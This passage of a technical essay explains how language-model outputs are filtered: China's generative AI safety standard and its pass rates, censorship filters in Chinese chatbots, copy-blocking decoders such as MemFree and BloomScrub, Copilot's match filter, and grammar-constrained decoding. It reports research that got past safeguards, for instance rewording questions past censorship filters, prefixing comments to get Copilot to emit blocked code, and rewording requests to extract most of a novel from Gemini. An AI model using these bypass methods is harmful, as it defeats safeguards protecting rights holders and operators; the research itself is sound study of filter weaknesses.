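- **Output on a device.** If the model runs on a phone or computer, a security module there must review what it generates, using technologies such as keyword libraries.

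Only the third rule can reduce an output's probability to zero. A model may still write a word that a company removed from its training data, and a harmless prompt can lead to a forbidden reply. For models on a company's own servers, which include the big chatbots, the standard doesn't specifically require a keyword filter on the output. It relies on testing the model and having staff monitor the service.

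### Classifiers, test questions and pass rates

The standard's provision on classifiers is very short. Classifiers, which companies generally use to filter training data and assess generated content, should cover all 31 risks. The standard sets no maximum for the share of harmful texts a classifier may miss.

The testing provisions are much more detailed. Each company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least monthly. The largest has at least 2,000 questions to test whether the model's answers are safe, with at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that the keyword library covers and at least 20 on each of the others. A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse.

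The third question bank has at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". This discourages crude filtering, because a model that refused everything that mentions politics could pass the refusal test but would fail this one.

The assessor draws random samples and compares the results with fixed pass rates. An item passes if it contains none of the relevant risks. The last column is calculated from the standard's figures.

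| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass rate | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% safe | 160 |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | at least 98% safe | 2% of the sample |
| Generated content, by hand | 1,000 questions | at least 90% safe | 100 |
| Generated content, by software | 1,000 questions | at least 90% safe | 100 |
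| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | at least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | at most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Of these, only the 90% rate appears in the main text as a requirement. The others, like the size of the keyword library, are in an appendix that the standard labels "for reference".

### What a passing service may get wrong

The test questions deliberately probe the listed risks, so 100 unsafe answers in 1,000 does not mean that a tenth of ordinary conversations go wrong. A model with an 11% chance of giving an unsafe answer to each question, which is above the limit, still has about a one in six chance of passing with 100 or fewer unsafe answers in a sample of 1,000. A stricter pass rate would reduce this problem, but even a model with a perfect score on 1,000 questions could have a true failure rate of a few in a thousand.

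A single average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. Suppose a company's question banks are the minimum size and include 50 safety questions and 20 refusal questions on the promotion of terrorism. A model that fails all of them adds at most 50 failures to the first test, which allows 100. In the second test, a sample of 300 from the 500 questions would contain about 12 of the 20, and the limit is 15 failures. If the model does well on everything else, it will probably pass both tests. A separate pass rate for each risk would catch this, but the standard doesn't set one.

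The company also writes its own questions. The standard suggests using a bank of test questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but doesn't require new questions for the retest. A model could therefore score well because its developer trained it on the test.

A filter wouldn't change the 90% figure in any case, because the standard defines "model-generated content" as what the model produces directly, before any other processing. The test therefore measures the original distribution a, not the filtered one. Suppose a model gives 100 unsafe answers in the test, and a keyword filter would block 60 of them. The model passes with or without the filter, and the standard sets no limit on the 40 that would reach users.

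The keyword filter in this example can guarantee that no reply containing a listed string gets out, which the test can't guarantee. But the 40 remaining answers are unsafe even though they contain no listed string. The software version of the test also misses such answers if it uses only keywords, which is a good reason to have people check a sample too.

The law behind the standard sets no acceptable rate of violations. According to Pan and Xu, the Interim Measures of 2023, China's main regulation on generative AI, prohibit content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Nothing in the standard suggests that a company whose model scores 90% is excused for the other 10%. A company that wants to avoid penalties therefore has a reason to add a blunt filter to a model that has already passed.

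### What changed from the 2024 document

The standard grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, available in English as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Both documents set the same pass rates and the same minimum sizes for the keyword library and question banks. They differ in how firmly the rules apply and where they apply.

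| Subject | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 keywords, weekly updates | A "should" in the main text | Firmer wording, but in the reference appendix |
| Software tests of output | One with keywords and one with a classifier, each with a 90% pass rate | One test with "technical means such as" both |
| Users who enter banned material | Measures such as suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | The company sets and announces the limit |
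| Models on phones and computers | No specific rule | Review of output with technologies such as keyword libraries |

The older document stated that failing a "should" provision, such as the one on the number of keywords, did not affect the overall verdict, so a company with only 5,000 keywords could still report that it fully met the requirements. The new standard drops that statement but puts the figure in an appendix for reference, so its exact force is unclear. A companion standard on training data may be stricter, since CSET's translation of a draft puts the keyword requirements in a "normative" appendix.

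### Enforcement

Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed the filing process in 2024. They also quote a Carnegie Endowment account of audits in which CAC teams looked for high rates of appropriate responses to politically sensitive questions. If that account is right, the regulator also judges services by how often they respond appropriately.

The CAC began a campaign against AI abuses in April 2026. Its targets included unregistered models and inadequate content filters, and the first phase removed more than 14,000 AI products, according to *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (王, 2026), a German-language article on a Chinese state website. Alibaba's response included improving its keyword interception. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the operators of the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot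 had tightened their review of training data and output. Beijing's authorities had told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material. Keyword filters have the same difficulty with variants, since a ban on "toad" misses "t0ad".

These reports give counts of deletions, accounts and apps, but neither mentions a service that failed the 90% test, so it's hard to tell whether anyone enforces the pass rates after a service has launched. CSET doubts that the standard's stricter measures can be enforced, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) adds that China's standards body often delays publication of the full text of new standards by months, which makes outside checks harder.

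### How Chinese chatbots filter in practice

The best evidence on actual filters predates the new standard. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested five chatbots in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between their browser and the companies' servers, which let them tell a block by a separate filter from a refusal by the model.

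All five services filtered both input and output. In DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao, the input filter behaved like a keyword match. If it blocked a question once, it blocked it all five times it was asked. Every question blocked by an input filter contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself. These four services all blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?" in Chinese. The phrase is code for 4 June, the date of the Tiananmen Square crackdown in 1989, so somebody had evidently added it to the keyword list.

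Output filters were much less consistent. Of the 349 queries that Ablove and colleagues count as output-blocked, only 29 had their replies blocked in all five runs. Even a filter with fixed rules can produce this inconsistency, because the model writes a different reply each time and only some replies break the rules. DeepSeek regularly blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?", since almost any correct answer contains the name Xi Jinping.

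Many of these blocks, like some of ChatGPT's blocks on names, came too late to guarantee that the text never reached the user. DeepSeek and Qwen had on average sent almost a full answer to the user's computer before the filter acted. In one case Qwen sent a complete answer naming Xi, then replaced it with a content security warning. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes how DeepSeek began a list of Chinese Nobel laureates and deleted the whole text when "Liu…" appeared, the start of the dissident Liu Xiaobo's name. For every blocked question, Ablove and colleagues also found rewordings that got past the filters.

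Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of the questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. The services evidently use different keyword lists, even though the same rule governs the size and coverage of their libraries. Some of the difference may also come from the models, since a model that avoids a subject gives its output filter nothing to block.

Models do avoid subjects, and at least in DeepSeek, avoidance seems more common than outright blocking. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent DeepSeek-R1 646 prompts on topics censored in China through its API. Twelve got no answer, and the API explicitly rejected four of those. Another 72 got an answer that contained none of the topic's keywords, although the model had used at least one in its reasoning. Comparing keywords is a rough way to detect avoidance, but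 the gap between 12 and 72 is large.

Pan and Xu found the same tendency when they compared Chinese and foreign models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. They caution that the comparison can't prove that regulation is the cause. They also found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. The bank of questions that models should answer is supposed to prevent this kind of false positive.

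Testing the raw model gives companies a reason to build restrictions into the model itself. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter on a company's servers affects only that company's service, while a restriction in the model's weights (its learned numbers) remains in every copy of the model. Several of the leading Chinese models are free to download. A developer abroad who runs one of them avoids the 10,000-keyword filter but still gets any tendency to refuse that the model learned in training, though further training can weaken it.

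## Filters that block copied text

The list of strings that a copying filter forbids can be compiled automatically because they are passages from the model's training data, whereas people have to choose the entries in a keyword library. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the right prompt can make them reproduce a passage word for word or nearly so. This can expose private details such as phone numbers or infringe copyright. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. Most challenge the training, but a growing number concern outputs that match or resemble a protected work.

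A filter can rule out exact copies, but copies with small changes are much harder to rule out. Models readily produce these altered copies, sometimes because of the filter.

### MemFree decoding

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, wanted to know how much a perfect ban on exact copying would achieve. They built a decoder called MemFree, which stops a model from writing any sequence of ten tokens on a list drawn from its training data. It repeats these steps for every token:

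1. The model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program picks one as a candidate.
2. The program joins the candidate to the nine tokens before it, which makes a sequence of ten.
3. It looks this sequence up in a record of the training data.
4. If the sequence is there, the program sets the candidate's probability to zero and picks again from the rest. Otherwise it adds the candidate to the text and moves on.

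The researchers preferred this to rejecting whole replies, because a model that has firmly memorised a passage will write it again on every attempt, leaving the user with nothing. They chose ten tokens as a compromise, because shorter sequences would include many everyday phrases and longer ones would let more copied text through.

The training data in the experiments was the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. No program can search that much text before every token, so the researchers made the record smaller. They kept only the ten-token sequences that occur ten or more times in the Pile, since models are most likely to memorise text that appears repeatedly in their training data, and stored these sequences compactly in a Bloom filter.

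### A Bloom filter with ten switches

A Bloom filter is a compact way to check whether an item is on a list without storing the list. It has a long row of switches, all off at first, and a few hash functions, which are fixed rules that each turn any item into a position in the row. To add an item, the program turns on the switches at all of that item's positions. To look up an item, it checks the switches at that item's positions. If any switch is off, the item can't be on the list.

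A toy version might have ten switches, numbered 0 to 9, and two hash functions for four-letter words. Both functions number the letters from a = 1 to z = 26. The first adds the four numbers and keeps the last digit of the sum. The second multiplies the numbers by 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order, adds the results and keeps the last digit. The letters of "toad" are 20, 15, 1 and 4. Their sum is 40, so the first function picks switch 0. The second function's sum is 20 + 30 + 3 + 16 = 69, so it picks switch 9.

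The list contains "toad" and "frog", which turn on switches 0, 5, 6 and 9.

| Word | Positions | Switches | Filter's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toad | 0 and 9 | both on | on the list | yes |
| frog | 6 and 5 | both on | on the list | yes |
| newt | 2 and 3 | both off | not on the list | yes |
| mole | 5 and 9 | both on | on the list | no |

The filter wrongly reports that "mole" was added, because "frog" turned on switch 5 and "toad" turned on switch 9. Such false positives can happen because words share switches to keep the filter small. False negatives can't happen, because adding a word turns on all of its switches and nothing turns them off.

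More switches make false positives rarer. For a false positive rate f, the filter needs

−ln f/(ln 2)²

switches per item, each of which takes one bit of memory. For the 1% rate that Ippolito and colleagues used, this comes to about 9.6 bits per sequence, with seven hash functions. Their filter took up 1.6 gigabytes, which has room for about 1.3 billion sequences. A filter with every ten-token sequence in the Pile, including those that occur only once, would have needed 40.5 gigabytes. Lookups are also fast: 10,000 of them took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

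### What MemFree guarantees

Let S be the set of ten-token sequences that occur at least ten times in the Pile. MemFree guarantees that

p(y) > 0 implies that reply y completes no sequence in S.

This guarantee holds for every prompt, and the Bloom filter's errors don't weaken it, since they only block extra text. At a 1% error rate, the filter has about a 40% chance of wrongly blocking at least one of the model's first-choice tokens in a 50-token reply that copies nothing. The model then uses its next choice, which usually does little harm.

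The guarantee doesn't cover a passage that occurs nine times in the Pile, or a copied run of nine tokens. This matters for privacy because a phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, and one person's details may well appear on only a few pages.

Ippolito and colleagues tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, in four sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters (learned numbers). They gave each model the first 50 tokens of passages from the Pile and had it write the next 50, always choosing the most probable token that the filter allowed. Without a filter, the largest model exactly reproduced the continuations of more than 12,000 passages. With MemFree, it did so for four, which were not in the filter because each occurred fewer than ten times in the Pile.

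MemFree also blocked legitimate text. In standard benchmarks, a forbidden sequence appeared in 88.6% of the reference summaries of American bills, partly because of official titles such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974", and in 99.6% of the reference answers for one set of Russian texts. GPT-Neo's vocabulary suits English, so it breaks a Russian word into many tokens, and a few ordinary words can fill a ten-token sequence. A developer could reduce these false positives by leaving laws and encyclopedias out of the filter or by using longer sequences.

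### One changed word in ten

MemFree blocks nearly all verbatim copying, but many replies were still recognisable copies. The models changed a spelling, a space or a punctuation mark, or replaced "and" with "&", and then continued the memorised text.

The opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* shows how this happens. For simplicity, we treat each word as one token and assume the filter contains every ten-word sequence in the sentence.

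1. The model writes "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a single". The next word should be "man", but that would complete a forbidden sequence, so the program masks it and the model writes "gentleman".
2. Every ten-word sequence that includes "gentleman" is new. The next nine words therefore pass without trouble: "in possession of a good fortune, must be in".
3. The word "want" would complete another forbidden sequence. The model writes "need" and finishes with "of a wife".

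The result satisfies the rule with 21 of Austen's 23 words in their original places. In general, one change in every ten tokens is enough, so up to 90% of a passage can stay unchanged. Most replies in the GPT-Neo tests needed fewer than five changes in 50 tokens.

Ippolito and colleagues measured near-copying with the BLEU score, which compares the short runs of words in two texts and equals 1 if the texts are identical. They counted a reply as an approximate copy if it scored above 0.75 against the true continuation, a deliberately strict threshold. MemFree lowered the scores considerably, especially for passages that occur often in the training data, but the average score was still about 0.6 at every model size. For 0.16% of the passages, MemFree made the reply noticeably more similar to the original, because the forced change happened to push the model back towards the original text.

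Adding the near-copies to the filter isn't practical. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. A Bloom filter with a 1% error rate would need about 1.5 terabytes to store the variants of that one passage.

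Cooper and colleagues also show that models favour slightly altered copies even without a copying filter. They gave the largest version of Llama 2 50-token excerpts from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability that it would produce the novel's next 50 tokens. They allowed up to five inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, and called a passage extractable if the total probability of the exact text and its near-copies was at least 0.001. Of the 4,324 extractable passages, the model could not reproduce 1,289 exactly, because it drew only from its 40 most probable tokens at each step and the exact text required a token outside the 40. A test for exact copies would miss these passages, including one for which the model had a 0.777 probability of producing a version that differed from the book only by a space after a dash.

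### GitHub Copilot's 150 characters

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, has had a filter for copied code since June 2022. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) describes an optional setting that blocked suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. The filter compares each suggestion, together with the code around it, against an index of public code on GitHub. It drops the whole suggestion if it finds a match, whereas MemFree would change one token and continue generating.

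GitHub's rule is syntactic, like MemFree's, but less exact. GitHub has not published the algorithm, and its current documentation describes a comparison of "about 150 characters" that also catches near matches, so outsiders can't say exactly which strings have probability zero.

Ippolito and colleagues tested the filter with a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number. When they typed the beginning of the function, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they put a comment sign in front of each line, Copilot wrote out the entire function in the same format. It also completed the function when they translated some of the variable names into French, and it used French names in the rest. A programmer might do either of these things without trying to get around a filter.

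Copilot also produced near-copies when the researchers gave it the beginning of a common text. It continued a standard software licence but misspelt "redistribute" and put a few words in capitals, and the filter let the text through. Some copies passed with only their spacing changed, although GitHub had said the filter ignored spacing. The researchers suspect the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

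The researchers found the same ability in general-purpose models. One version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, recited 30 of 42 open-source licences when given the first 100 words of each. When the researchers typed those words in lower case, it still recited 25, now in lower case, so a case-sensitive filter would miss them.

The filter probably makes little difference to most of a programmer's work. GitHub (2023) estimated that fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code, and that most matches occur in empty or nearly empty files, where the model has little context. Many matching fragments appear in dozens or hundreds of projects under different licences, so it is often unclear whose code the suggestion copies.

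The index also leaves out private projects and all code published outside GitHub, and GitHub rebuilds it only every few months. A suggestion can therefore reproduce code published last week, or code from another website, without setting off the filter. Copilot's coding agent, which carries out whole programming tasks on its own, doesn't support blocking at all, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). Even if the user has chosen to block matches, the agent keeps the matching code and highlights it in a log with a link to the source.

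### BloomScrub

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, tried to avoid the small forced changes that MemFree makes. Their system, BloomScrub, lets the model finish its reply and then has a second model rewrite it:

1. A Bloom filter checks every run of 25 characters in the reply against a collection of protected texts. The program joins overlapping matches, so 30 matches in a row reveal a quote of 25 + 30 − 1 = 54 characters.
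2. If the longest quote reaches a set limit, such as 50 characters, a language model paraphrases the reply, with an instruction to completely reword that quote.
3. The program checks the new version and repeats the process, up to five times in the experiments.
4. If a long quote still remains, the program can replace the reply with "Sorry, I am unable to respond."

The final check and the refusal guarantee that the output contains no quote from the collection that is longer than the limit. Paraphrasing alone only makes such quotes rare. The check can't miss one because a Bloom filter has no false negatives.

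Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 New York Times articles until it copied from them often, and did the same with 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They gave it the first 200 tokens of each article and compared its continuation with the real one. The table shows the longest exact match, in characters, between any continuation and its article.

| Method | New York Times | CNN and Daily Mail |
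|---|---|---|
| No defence | 542 | 314 |
| Instruction not to reproduce articles | 542 | 575 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub without refusals | 54 | 50 |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 |

Instructing the model not to reproduce news articles did not help with the worst cases. MemFree did far better, but its copied runs of 73 and 164 characters seem too long. In this test it blocked every six-token sequence in the collection, and the five tokens it allows make up only about 20 characters of ordinary English.

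The most likely explanation is the same weakness that let "toad" past a ban on a single token. MemFree looks up tokens, while the table counts characters, so copied text can pass the filter and still be counted if it is split into different tokens. BloomScrub checks characters, so a different split doesn't affect it.

Even when MemFree does change the text, the change often doesn't help much. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hurricane report in which MemFree's only visible effects were "forecast" in place of "forecasted" and an extra space. A paraphrase can restructure the whole sentence, but MemFree never revises words it has already accepted, and the model returns to the memorised text after each change.

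With refusals turned off, 10.9% of BloomScrub's replies on the New York Times articles still contained a quote of more than 50 characters from somewhere in the collection. Many of these quotes contained long names, which paraphrasing can hardly change. "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" has 62 characters. With refusals turned on, the share fell to zero, but the system would then refuse any reply that had to include the church's full name.

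Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. In one example from the paper, the model's original passage about Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official nicknamed "Chemical Ali", began with a garbled reference to his "chemical nickname". After two rewrites, the passage described him as an "infamous chemical engineer". The original attributed the delay in his execution to political rather than legal reasons, but the second rewrite attributed it to the complexity of the trials. BloomScrub guarantees that the wording is not copied, but it cannot detect factual changes. The average loss was modest. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, a judge model's score for faithfulness to the original fell from 2.8 to 2.5 out of 5.

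### Limiting copying without a list

A newer method doesn't need a list of protected texts. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, combine two models. One is a capable model that may have memorised protected works. The other is a weaker "safe" model, trained only on text in the public domain or under open licences. At each step, the program multiplies a power of one model's probabilities by a power of the other's and rescales the results to sum to 1:

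p(t) ∝ s(t)^w · r(t)^(1−w).

Here s(t) is the safe model's probability for token t, r(t) is the capable model's, and the weight w lies between 0 and 1. The program raises w when the two models' predictions differ greatly, which often means the capable model is reproducing memorized text.

For example, suppose only two tokens are possible, and the capable model gives the next word of a novel a probability of 0.99 while the safe model gives it 0.01. With w = 0.5, each token ends up with a probability of 0.5. If this happened 50 times in a row, the probability of reciting the whole passage would fall from about 0.6 to less than one in a hundred trillion.

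The method guarantees that the distribution of replies stays within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, of the safe model's. Unlike MemFree, it gives no string probability zero, but its limit covers near-copies as well as exact ones. In tests with passages from 16 novels, the method removed up to 75% of the difference in copying between the capable model and the safe one.

The limit applies to each reply separately, which can be a serious weakness. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this type of guarantee with an arbitrarily small limit and still let a user recover the entire training set by asking enough questions, because each answer leaks a little of it. The proof uses artificial models, so it shows that the guarantee alone doesn't prevent this, not that a user could do it to He and colleagues' system.

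### A novel from Gemini and Grok

MemFree and BloomScrub are research systems. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four commercial chatbots prevented copying by trying to extract whole books from them in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and then kept asking for more.

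Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with requests to continue the text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Gemini reproduced 76.8% of the book nearly word for word, over 171 requests costing $2.44 in total. Grok reproduced 70.3% nearly word for word, over 52 requests costing $8.16. Gemini's longest single passage was 9,070 words.

Gemini had a safeguard against this. In early runs, it stopped returning text after a while and pointed to Google's documentation on reciting copyrighted material. The researchers avoided most of these stops by changing some settings and rewording their requests. Grok showed no sign of such a filter with this book, though it eventually refused to continue George Orwell's *1984*.

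Ahmed and colleagues' method allows for small changes in copied text, which MemFree does not. They find all the runs of words that the book and the model's text share in the same order, join runs separated by at most two words, and discard anything shorter than 20 words. They then join the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and keep only those with at least 100 matching words. Changed words in the gaps don't break up a passage, though they don't count towards the total. A long passage with one word in ten replaced, as in the Austen example, would pass MemFree, but this method would count it as 90% copied.

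Most of the experiments, which included eleven books under copyright, recovered 10% of the text or less, so these results don't mean that any book is available on request. But a small share of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok produced was about 3,700 words.

### Matching strings and substantial similarity

In a copyright case, a US court asks whether someone copied the protected expression in a work and whether the result is substantially similar to it. Copyright law sets no fixed length, such as ten tokens or 150 characters, at which copying becomes infringement. Anyone may use the facts and ideas in a work. Even substantial copying may be lawful as fair use, which depends on factors such as the purpose of the copy, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. A filter that only matches strings can't assess most of these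 questions.

The table compares the two tests, assuming the filter contains every ten-token sequence from the texts in question. The last column gives the likely outcome under US law, but real cases would depend on their details.

| Output | Ten-token filter | Copyright law |
|---|---|---|
| A chapter of a recent novel, word for word | blocked | probably infringes |
| The same chapter with one word in ten changed | passes | probably infringes |
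| A close retelling with the same characters and scenes | passes | may infringe |
| A news story's facts in new words | passes | lawful |
| One sentence quoted in a book review | blocked | usually fair use |
| A page of *Frankenstein* | blocked | lawful, since the copyright has expired |

In the book experiments, GPT-4.1 retold the opening of *A Game of Thrones* with the same characters meeting the same enemies in the same forest, but shared no long passage with the book. Ahmed and colleagues saw similar imitation from all four models. They don't count it as extraction, and a filter that checks output against a list of strings would not catch it.

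Courts have only begun to deal with outputs. Lemley, who has represented AI companies in several of these cases, and Cooper list two 2025 decisions in which New York judges let claims about substantially similar outputs go ahead. In 2024, a California court dismissed the much broader claim that every output of a model infringes the books it was trained on. In Germany, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics infringed copyright and that the model contained a copy of the lyrics. The case was under appeal in early 2026. In Britain, the High Court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

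Other disputes involve questions that a copying filter doesn't address. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* think that news publishers can win by showing either that chatbots use their prose or that AI companies' use of their work dilutes the market for human journalism. A filter that blocked every long quote would help AI companies against the first argument but not the second. The Third Circuit, a US appeals court, also ruled against a defunct legal research startup in a dispute over Westlaw's content, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI.

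Filters could still affect whether a court decides that a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to decide that it does only if the work is easy to extract. On that view, a company with an effective output filter would be in a better position than one without, even if the two models had memorised the same books. The argument would be much weaker for a model that anyone can download, because users can run it without the filter.

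## Grammar-constrained decoding of structured output

Programs that use a language model's output often need it in an exact format. If a shop lets a model decide on refunds, for example, its payment program can't read "Sure, I'll refund the $50!", but it can read `{"refund":50}`, which is JSON, a common text format for passing data between programs. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces such a format by masking every token that would break it. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes constrained decoding as the dominant technology for this purpose. OpenAI and Google both offer it to developers.

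Grammar-constrained decoding allows only strings that fit a grammar, so it controls the format of output much more strictly than a blocklist, which excludes only a few strings. Most formats still leave plenty of room for harmful content.

### Masking with a grammar

A grammar is a set of rules that generates every permitted string and no others. The shop's grammar could have three rules:

- *reply* → `{"refund":` *amount* `}`
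- *amount* → `0`, or a digit from 1 to 9 followed by *digits*
- *digits* → nothing, or a digit from 0 to 9 followed by *digits*

To generate a string, one starts with *reply* and keeps replacing the italicized placeholders until only characters remain. Formally, a grammar consists of the placeholders, the characters that can appear in a finished string, the replacement rules and the placeholder to start from. The set of strings it can generate is its language. In the filter rule, b(y) = 1 if y is in the language and 0 otherwise.

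Developers rarely write out such rules themselves. They usually write a JSON Schema, which describes the fields that the data must have, and a program called a grammar engine translates it. Here the schema would require a single field, "refund", with a whole number of at least 0. (Real JSON also permits spaces between symbols, which these rules leave out.)

The engine then works alongside the model:

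1. It keeps track of how far the text has got in the grammar, which is known as the parser state.
2. It finds every token that could come next and still leave a way to complete a permitted string.
3. It masks all other tokens and rescales the rest.
4. The program draws a token and adds it to the text, and the engine updates the parser state.

This repeats until the program draws the end-of-text token, which the mask allows only after a complete permitted string.

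For example, suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens: `Sure`, `{"`, `refund`, `":`, `0`, `5`, `50`, `}`, `0}` and the end-of-text token.

| Text so far | Tokens that the mask allows | Token drawn |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `refund` | `refund` |
| `{"refund` | `":` | `":` |
| `{"refund":` | `0`, `5`, `50`, `0}` | `5` |
| `{"refund":5` | `0`, `5`, `50`, `}`, `0}` | `0}` |
| `{"refund":50}` | end of text | end of text |

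The model might give `Sure` a probability of 0.95 at the start, but only `{"` fits the grammar, so the probability of `{"` rises to 1. The grammar allows more than one token only at the fourth and fifth steps.

When the grammar allows only one next token, some engines save time by inserting it without running the model. In one of Geng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constrained decoding. It took 6.4 milliseconds with Guidance, which inserts tokens this way, and 30 with llama.cpp's engine, which doesn't.

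### Finite automata and pushdown automata

The engine must track the parser state quickly, and for simple grammars it can do this with a finite automaton, a fixed number of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a character. The automaton begins in a start state and follows the matching arrow for each character it reads. It accepts a string if it ends in a state marked as final, and rejects it if it ends elsewhere or finds no matching arrow.

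The refund grammar needs 14 states. Eleven of them spell out `{"refund":`, one for the start and one after each of the ten characters. From the last of these, a 0 leads to a state whose only arrow is `}`, because the grammar doesn't allow amounts like 05. Any other digit leads to a state where every digit loops back to the same state and `}` is also allowed. In both cases, `}` leads to the final state.

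Finite automata can recognise dates, phone numbers, lists of permitted words and any other pattern that a regular expression can describe. They can't recognise nesting of unlimited depth, as in `[[[]]]`, because they can't count without limit. Suppose an automaton with 100 states reads 100 opening brackets. Counting the starting state, it goes through a sequence of 101 states, so it must be in the same state after two different numbers of brackets. It can't distinguish those two numbers afterwards, so it must either accept a string with too few closing brackets or reject one with the right number.

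A pushdown automaton solves this by adding a stack, a memory from which only the most recently added item can be removed. It adds a marker for every opening bracket, removes one for every closing bracket, and accepts only if the stack is empty at the end. Koo, Liu and He (2024), in *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding*, note that pushdown automata that never have more than one possible move can handle the syntax of most programming languages. Their system reports an error if a grammar would allow more than one move at any point, and whoever wrote the grammar has to rewrite it.

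A stack still isn't enough to check that a program declares every variable before using it or that it treats numbers as numbers. Those checks need the more powerful constraints that developers apply to generated code.

### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

Grammars describe characters or small units such as names, numbers and brackets, and a model's tokens often don't match them. The token `0}` in the refund example finishes the amount and closes the object. In Koo and colleagues' example, `foo(x="bar")`, a model may use the token `x="`, which contains a variable name, an operator and the start of a string.

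The easy way to handle tokens that span more than one grammar symbol is to exclude them, but this can make the model worse at its task. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) had Mistral 7B answer school maths problems in JSON. It got 41.5% right without constraints, 30.8% with an engine that excluded these tokens, and 41.8% with one that allowed every token that fitted the grammar. Excluding the tokens forced the model to split its text in ways it would rarely produce without constraints, which made its later predictions worse.

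Koo and colleagues handle straddling tokens by converting the automaton to read tokens instead of characters. For each state and each token, their program runs the token's characters through the original automaton. If they all fit, it draws an arrow for that token from that state to the one the characters lead to. If they don't, it draws no arrow, and the mask removes the token in that state. In the refund automaton, the program draws an arrow for `0}` from the state after `5` straight to the final state. The program does this once, before the model starts writing.

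Larger grammars usually have two layers. A lexer groups characters into symbols, and a parser checks the order of the symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates the difficulty using a grammar with two symbols. B is an "a" followed by one or more "b"s, C is an "a" followed by one or more "c"s, and a valid text alternates between them (BC, BCBC and so on). Suppose the text so far is "ab".

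| Next token | New text | Symbols | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | abb | B | allows it |
| a | aba | B, then the start of B or C | allows it, since C may follow |
| ac | abac | B, C | allows it |
| ab | abab | B, B | removes it |
| aba | ababa | B, B, then the start of B or C | removes it |
| c | abc | none | removes it |

Park and colleagues' program works out in advance which symbols each token can produce from each state of the lexer, then looks up the results while the model generates text. It takes 5 to 32 milliseconds per token. Some earlier engines needed more than half an hour to prepare for a grammar, which was too slow for applications where the grammar changes with every request.

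### When the format breaks anyway

If the masks are correct and the reply reaches the end-of-text token, the reply conforms to the grammar, whatever the prompt was. Real systems can fail to meet these conditions in several ways.

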